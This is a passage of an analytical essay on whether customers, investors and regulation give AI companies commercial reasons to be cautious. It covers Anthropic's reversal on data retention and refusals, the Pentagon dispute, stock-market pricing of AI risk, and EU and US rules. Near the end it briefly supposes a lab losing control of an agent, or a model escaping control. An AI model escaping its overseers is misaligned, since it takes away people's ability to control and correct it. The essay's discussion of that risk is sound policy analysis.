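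Customers mattered most in health care and finance. A participant from a bank said that people who lose trust in a bank's brand will not come back to it in the same way. Another participant worked for a small company that sold hiring software to firms that could not risk using biased products. The company expected to make no profit without those firms' trust. Responsibility also appealed to companies that lacked the computing power to compete in generative AI, and some wanted to distinguish themselves from large technology companies that had visibly cut their ethics teams.

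However, this kind of selling point is easy to fake. One participant said that companies were competing to look responsible about advanced AI, but did not have to do much because nobody agreed on how much was enough. The practitioner studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed contain a similar warning that arguments from profit tend to produce surface compliance. Independent measurement helps. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a case in which AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an outside audit published them.

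### What Anthropic's business customers wanted

Some customers press companies to weaken safety measures. When Anthropic first released its latest Fable and Mythos models in 2026, it required business customers to give up zero data retention so that it could store their data and monitor how they used the models. Customers objected to the data sharing, the models' cost and how often the models refused legitimate requests.

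Axios reported that in early September Anthropic released updated versions that addressed these complaints. The company also introduced a system meant to monitor business use for safety without storing customers' data. OpenAI had recently previewed a very similar system, so a customer who disliked Anthropic's terms could expect to find better ones elsewhere.

Zarkesh, the former Anthropic employee, counted this reversal as a safety policy abandoned under competition, which may be too harsh. Stored records could help investigators recognise an attack spread across many harmless-looking requests, but hackers could also steal them. The customers wanted one kind of safety, the confidentiality of their own data, and getting it may have weakened another kind, the protection of outsiders. If the new system catches as much misuse as stored records did, customer pressure led to a better product and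 nobody lost anything. Axios' account doesn't include the evidence needed to settle this, namely how much misuse the new system catches.

Customer complaints about refusals are a poor guide to how safe a model should be. Suppose a safeguard blocks 1,000 requests, of which 990 are legitimate and 10 would have helped a criminal (invented figures). The lab will hear from some of the 990 customers. If it loosens the safeguard and lets the other 10 through, the people who made them will not complain, and their victims may never learn that a model was involved. A lab that adjusts its safeguards in response to complaints will therefore keep loosening them unless it also measures the harm it lets through.

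Customers tolerate some inconvenience when they want a product enough. Demand for Astra was heavy even though its safeguards could interrupt legitimate work. Stricter safeguards would probably lose fewer customers for the lab with the best model than for a lab whose customers see little difference between it and its rivals. Anthropic's argument for staying at the frontier is right in this respect, provided that a leading lab uses its position to adopt stricter safeguards.

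### The Pentagon and a rival's deal

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department responded by cutting its use of Claude and labelling the company a supply chain risk. According to Axios, OpenAI announced a deal hours later to provide models for classified networks.

Refusing cost Anthropic business with a very large customer, and the label could also discourage the military's other suppliers from using Claude. But the military still got a capable model from OpenAI, so how much the refusal protected anyone depends on the terms OpenAI accepted. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but critics replied that its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens.

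The careful firm in the race models is in much the same position, because its caution puts it at a disadvantage while a rival does most of what it declined to do. A law barring every company from supplying AI for domestic surveillance would have changed this, because the Pentagon could not then have punished Anthropic by going to OpenAI.

Some consumers seem to have rewarded Anthropic. In the days after the dispute, Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart. This suggests that a well-publicised refusal can win customers as well as lose them, though not that consumers made up for the lost contracts. Downloads are a poor measure of revenue, and weeks of headlines might have raised any app's downloads.

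At about the same time, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. It thus kept a limit on how others used its models while loosening one on how it built them. The public could easily understand the limit on use, which did not require Anthropic to fall behind technically. A promise to pause is harder to explain to somebody choosing an app, and keeping it could have lost Anthropic its place at the frontier.

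### How investors price AI risk

Safety and security was the top AI concern among institutional investors, executives and the American public in Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026), which surveyed 102 investors, 105 executives and 1,000 American adults in April. Investors lose nothing by stating a concern in a survey, but they can lose money by underrating a risk, so share prices are a better test of whether they care about safety.

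Researchers usually measure the effect of news on a share by its *abnormal return*, the difference between its actual return and the return expected given the rest of the market. Jiang and co-authors applied this idea to AI incidents and, according to Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices react less to an incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of AI risk.

One possible reason is that investors had already marked the shares down when they read the warning, so they learned less from the accident. The company would then have taken the loss earlier rather than avoided it. But many warnings about AI are so general that investors can hardly have learned much from them. If a warning merely reduces the fall in share price after an accident, the market rewards the company for disclosing a risk without making its product any safer. The companies that disclose may also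 differ in other ways, such as size, that make their shares steadier.

Share prices can also understate how seriously investors take an incident. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), by the economics consultancy Brattle, points out that AI news about one company often moves the shares of others. Suppose a chatbot scandal lowers its maker's shares by 5 per cent and the industry index by 2 per cent. A study that benchmarks against the index will attribute only 3 per cent to the scandal, although the scandal caused the other 2 per cent too. Such spillovers also give firms a selfish reason to care about their rivals' safety.

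Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) studied how investors responded when ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made both the promise and the risks of AI more obvious. Their paper, *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, excludes technology companies, so its results concern firms that use AI. They judged how well each firm managed social risks by its environmental, social and governance ratings from before the release. Over about two weeks, shares in the lowest-rated fifth of firms lost 2.9 per cent relative to the return expected from market movements, while those in the highest-rated fifth gained about 1 per cent.

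The difference was larger among firms that were more exposed to AI. It came mainly from the social part of the ratings, especially how firms managed privacy and data security. Analysts' profit forecasts did not diverge between the two groups, but options that pay out if a share collapses became relatively more expensive for the badly rated firms. Investors therefore seem to have become more worried about rare disasters at those firms, without expecting lower profits in a normal year.

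In Ceccarelli and Wang's model, a firm's chance of an AI disaster is p₀ + ηz(1 − s)², where p₀ is a baseline risk, η measures how dangerous AI is for badly run firms, z is how much AI the firm uses, and s is the quality of its risk management from 0 to 1. Raising s from 0 to 0.5 removes three-quarters of the risk that AI adds, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 removes the remaining quarter. The data fit this shape, because the lowest-rated fifth of firms did clearly worse than the middle, while the differences among better firms were small. Investors who behave like this will penalize firms for poor risk management but give them little reward for making good risk management excellent.

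Among firms highly exposed to AI, a portfolio that bought the worst-rated shares and bet against the best-rated ones gained about 55 per cent between January 2023 and December 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang regard this gain as the extra return that investors demand for holding risky shares. If so, badly managed firms must pay more to raise money, which rewards caution. But the careless firms may simply have benefited more from the AI boom, or been lucky that no disaster came. Either way, investors who ignored the risk did well in those two years and might ignore it again.

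*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) looked for lasting effects of a wider range of risks. It sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk, published from 2016 to 2025, into broad categories and tested whether investors demanded a different return from shares that were sensitive to each. Only misinformation gave consistent results, even though companies almost never disclose harms like it in their filings. More news about misinformation tended to coincide with clearer regulation and less uncertainty about AI policy, so investors may have been pricing the expected government response rather than the harm to the public.

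### When a lab sells shares to the public

A lab that lists its shares has to file the same regular risk reports as other public companies, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not have to do while they were private. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) criticize a 2012 change in US law that made it easier for large private firms to avoid public reporting, and want Congress to reverse it. They also propose that listed companies promptly report important AI incidents in a dedicated section of an existing form, much as they already do for cyberattacks. Such a rule would be more like the one for mine owners, which reduced injuries, than the general warnings companies write now are.

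Shareholders can also sue. Brattle reports that AI cases made up more than 40 per cent of the securities class actions that a Stanford Law School database classed as current trends in 2025. Regulators can act too. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million for misleading investors about the risk that others would misuse its users' data.

These penalties are for misleading shareholders. A lab that clearly states in its annual report that its models might escape its control, and then trains a larger one, has probably protected itself against this kind of lawsuit. A stock market listing therefore encourages candour more reliably than caution. It may also reduce a lab's freedom to slow down, because a listed company has to satisfy investors' expectations of profit every quarter. One of Wang's interviewees said that start-ups have more room for responsible AI when they are not raising money,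 because they have less need to satisfy those expectations.

### Rules that managers expect

Nearly everyone Wang and colleagues interviewed mentioned legal compliance as a reason for companies to act. The argument works because executives already understand fines and employ lawyers to avoid them. Someone asking for money to test a product for bias can present the test as a cost of staying in business, without having to persuade the finance department to care about fairness.

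The prospect of a rule can encourage caution before the rule exists. A participant from finance said their company already followed standards stricter than the law in case the law changed. Others hoped that voluntary care would persuade regulators to leave them alone or to impose rules they could accept. But unpredictable rules can discourage caution. One participant said companies may avoid doing more than the law requires because a future law could conflict with what they had built.

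*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) reports a rare experiment on how managers respond to rules. In August 2019, the researchers surveyed 1,245 American managers at firms with at least 50 employees in health care, transport and retail. Every manager first read a paragraph about the benefits of AI. The control group then read that managers would need to think about transparency, bias, safety and privacy. Four other groups instead each read about a different kind of regulation: a proposed law on algorithms, the approach of their industry's own regulator, existing laws such as those on negligence and discrimination, or California's new privacy law.

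Because the control group also read about the risks, any difference between the groups should come mostly from learning about regulation. All four texts about regulation led managers to rate safety and accidents as more important than the control group did. Those who read about existing laws or the privacy law also gave more weight to privacy and data security.

The managers then divided an imaginary AI budget among six uses. Reading about the proposed law raised the share for developing an AI strategy by 3 percentage points, from an average of about 15 per cent. Most of the increase came out of the shares for training employees and buying AI software. Reading about the law also reduced the number of business processes in which managers planned to use AI by about 16 per cent. A reminder of existing law reduced that number at least as much.

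This is good evidence that information about rules can change managers' stated priorities more than a general reminder of the risks does. It is weaker evidence about safety. "Strategy" meant fitting AI into the company's business plans, which may or may not involve safety. Cutting training could make products less safe, since a lack of staff expertise is a common obstacle to responsible AI. The managers spent no real money, answered in about seven minutes, and worked in ordinary firms seven years before the events of 2026. Nobody has run a similar experiment on people who decide when a frontier lab releases a model.

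### Rules that now apply

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Next Web reported that, since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Allmendinger and colleagues note that firms providing high-risk systems must also report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

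A fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue equals about 11 days of revenue. A lab that expected to lose more than that by delaying a model might prefer to pay, if the fine were the only penalty. Losing access to the European market would cost far more, so the power to restrict sales is probably the stronger reason to comply. The Act also covers every developer that sells in Europe, wherever it is based, so a careful lab does not lose European customers to a rival based somewhere with laxer rules.

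Controls in the United States are less formal. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The government went further that summer and held back models made by both Anthropic and OpenAI. It allowed Anthropic's Mythos to return on a limited basis after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company's work with officials had "yielded significant progress", Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported.

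A lab that can satisfy officials quickly gets its product to market sooner, so these controls give labs a commercial reason to do some safety work. But a lab can only invest in meeting a standard if it knows what the standard is. Mark Pincus, who has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the interventions "hugely bearish" for investors, who might value labs less if officials could delay their best products. Clear benchmarks would reduce the uncertainty, though Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, warned that labs could try to game them.

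The American controls also did not cover Chinese rivals. Two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best American models on cybersecurity, and customers were already using more Chinese models to save money. A customer who cannot wait for an American model may therefore be able to use another supplier. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal did little to limit what it could buy.

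### Where awareness and profit agree

A company that knows about a risk is most likely to profit from caution when people can see the harm and tell which company caused it, buyers want to avoid it, and a rule binds both the company and its rivals. The table applies these conditions to five harms. The entries are judgements, and particular cases may differ.

| Harm | Can people see it? | Can they identify the firm? | Does the buyer care? | Does a rule bind rivals? |
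|---|---|---|---|---|
| A business customer's data leaks | Usually | Usually | Strongly | In many countries |
| A hiring tool discriminates | Only with good data | Often | Some do | In many countries, but it is hard to enforce |
| A model helps a criminal attack someone | The attack, but seldom the model's part in it | Seldom | Little, unless the buyer is the victim | Partly |
| AI spreads misinformation | In part | Seldom | Little | Rarely |
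| A lab loses control of an agent | Perhaps too late | After an investigation | Yes, but buyers can't judge the risk | In Europe, and informally in the United States |

Pressure from one source can sometimes make up for a lack of it from another. A rule matters most when buyers are indifferent, while a bank's customers may demand secure data even if the law is weak. An employee who knows about a risk has the most influence when caution is already profitable but managers haven't noticed, as when a biased product is about to lose the firm a large customer. Persuading managers to act on a danger to strangers is much harder, because evidence of the danger doesn't make caution profitable.

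The risk of losing control of a model does not fit these conditions well. Customers want agents that follow instructions, but they cannot tell a model with a one in a thousand chance of escaping from one with a one in a million chance, so a lab that spends a year making that improvement will have little evidence of it that customers can see. Only a regulator or an evaluator with access to the lab could recognise the difference, and it would take a rule to make rivals do the same work.

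Harms that buyers do care about may help bring in such rules. Max Tegmark told Axios that evidence of chatbots harming children had united politicians who normally agree on little. He expects the first laws to require companies to check, before a release, that a model does not push people towards self-harm, and thinks this could lead to broader testing. That is more a hope than a forecast, because grieving families can testify before Congress about harm from chatbots, while a future accident has no victims yet to press for testing.
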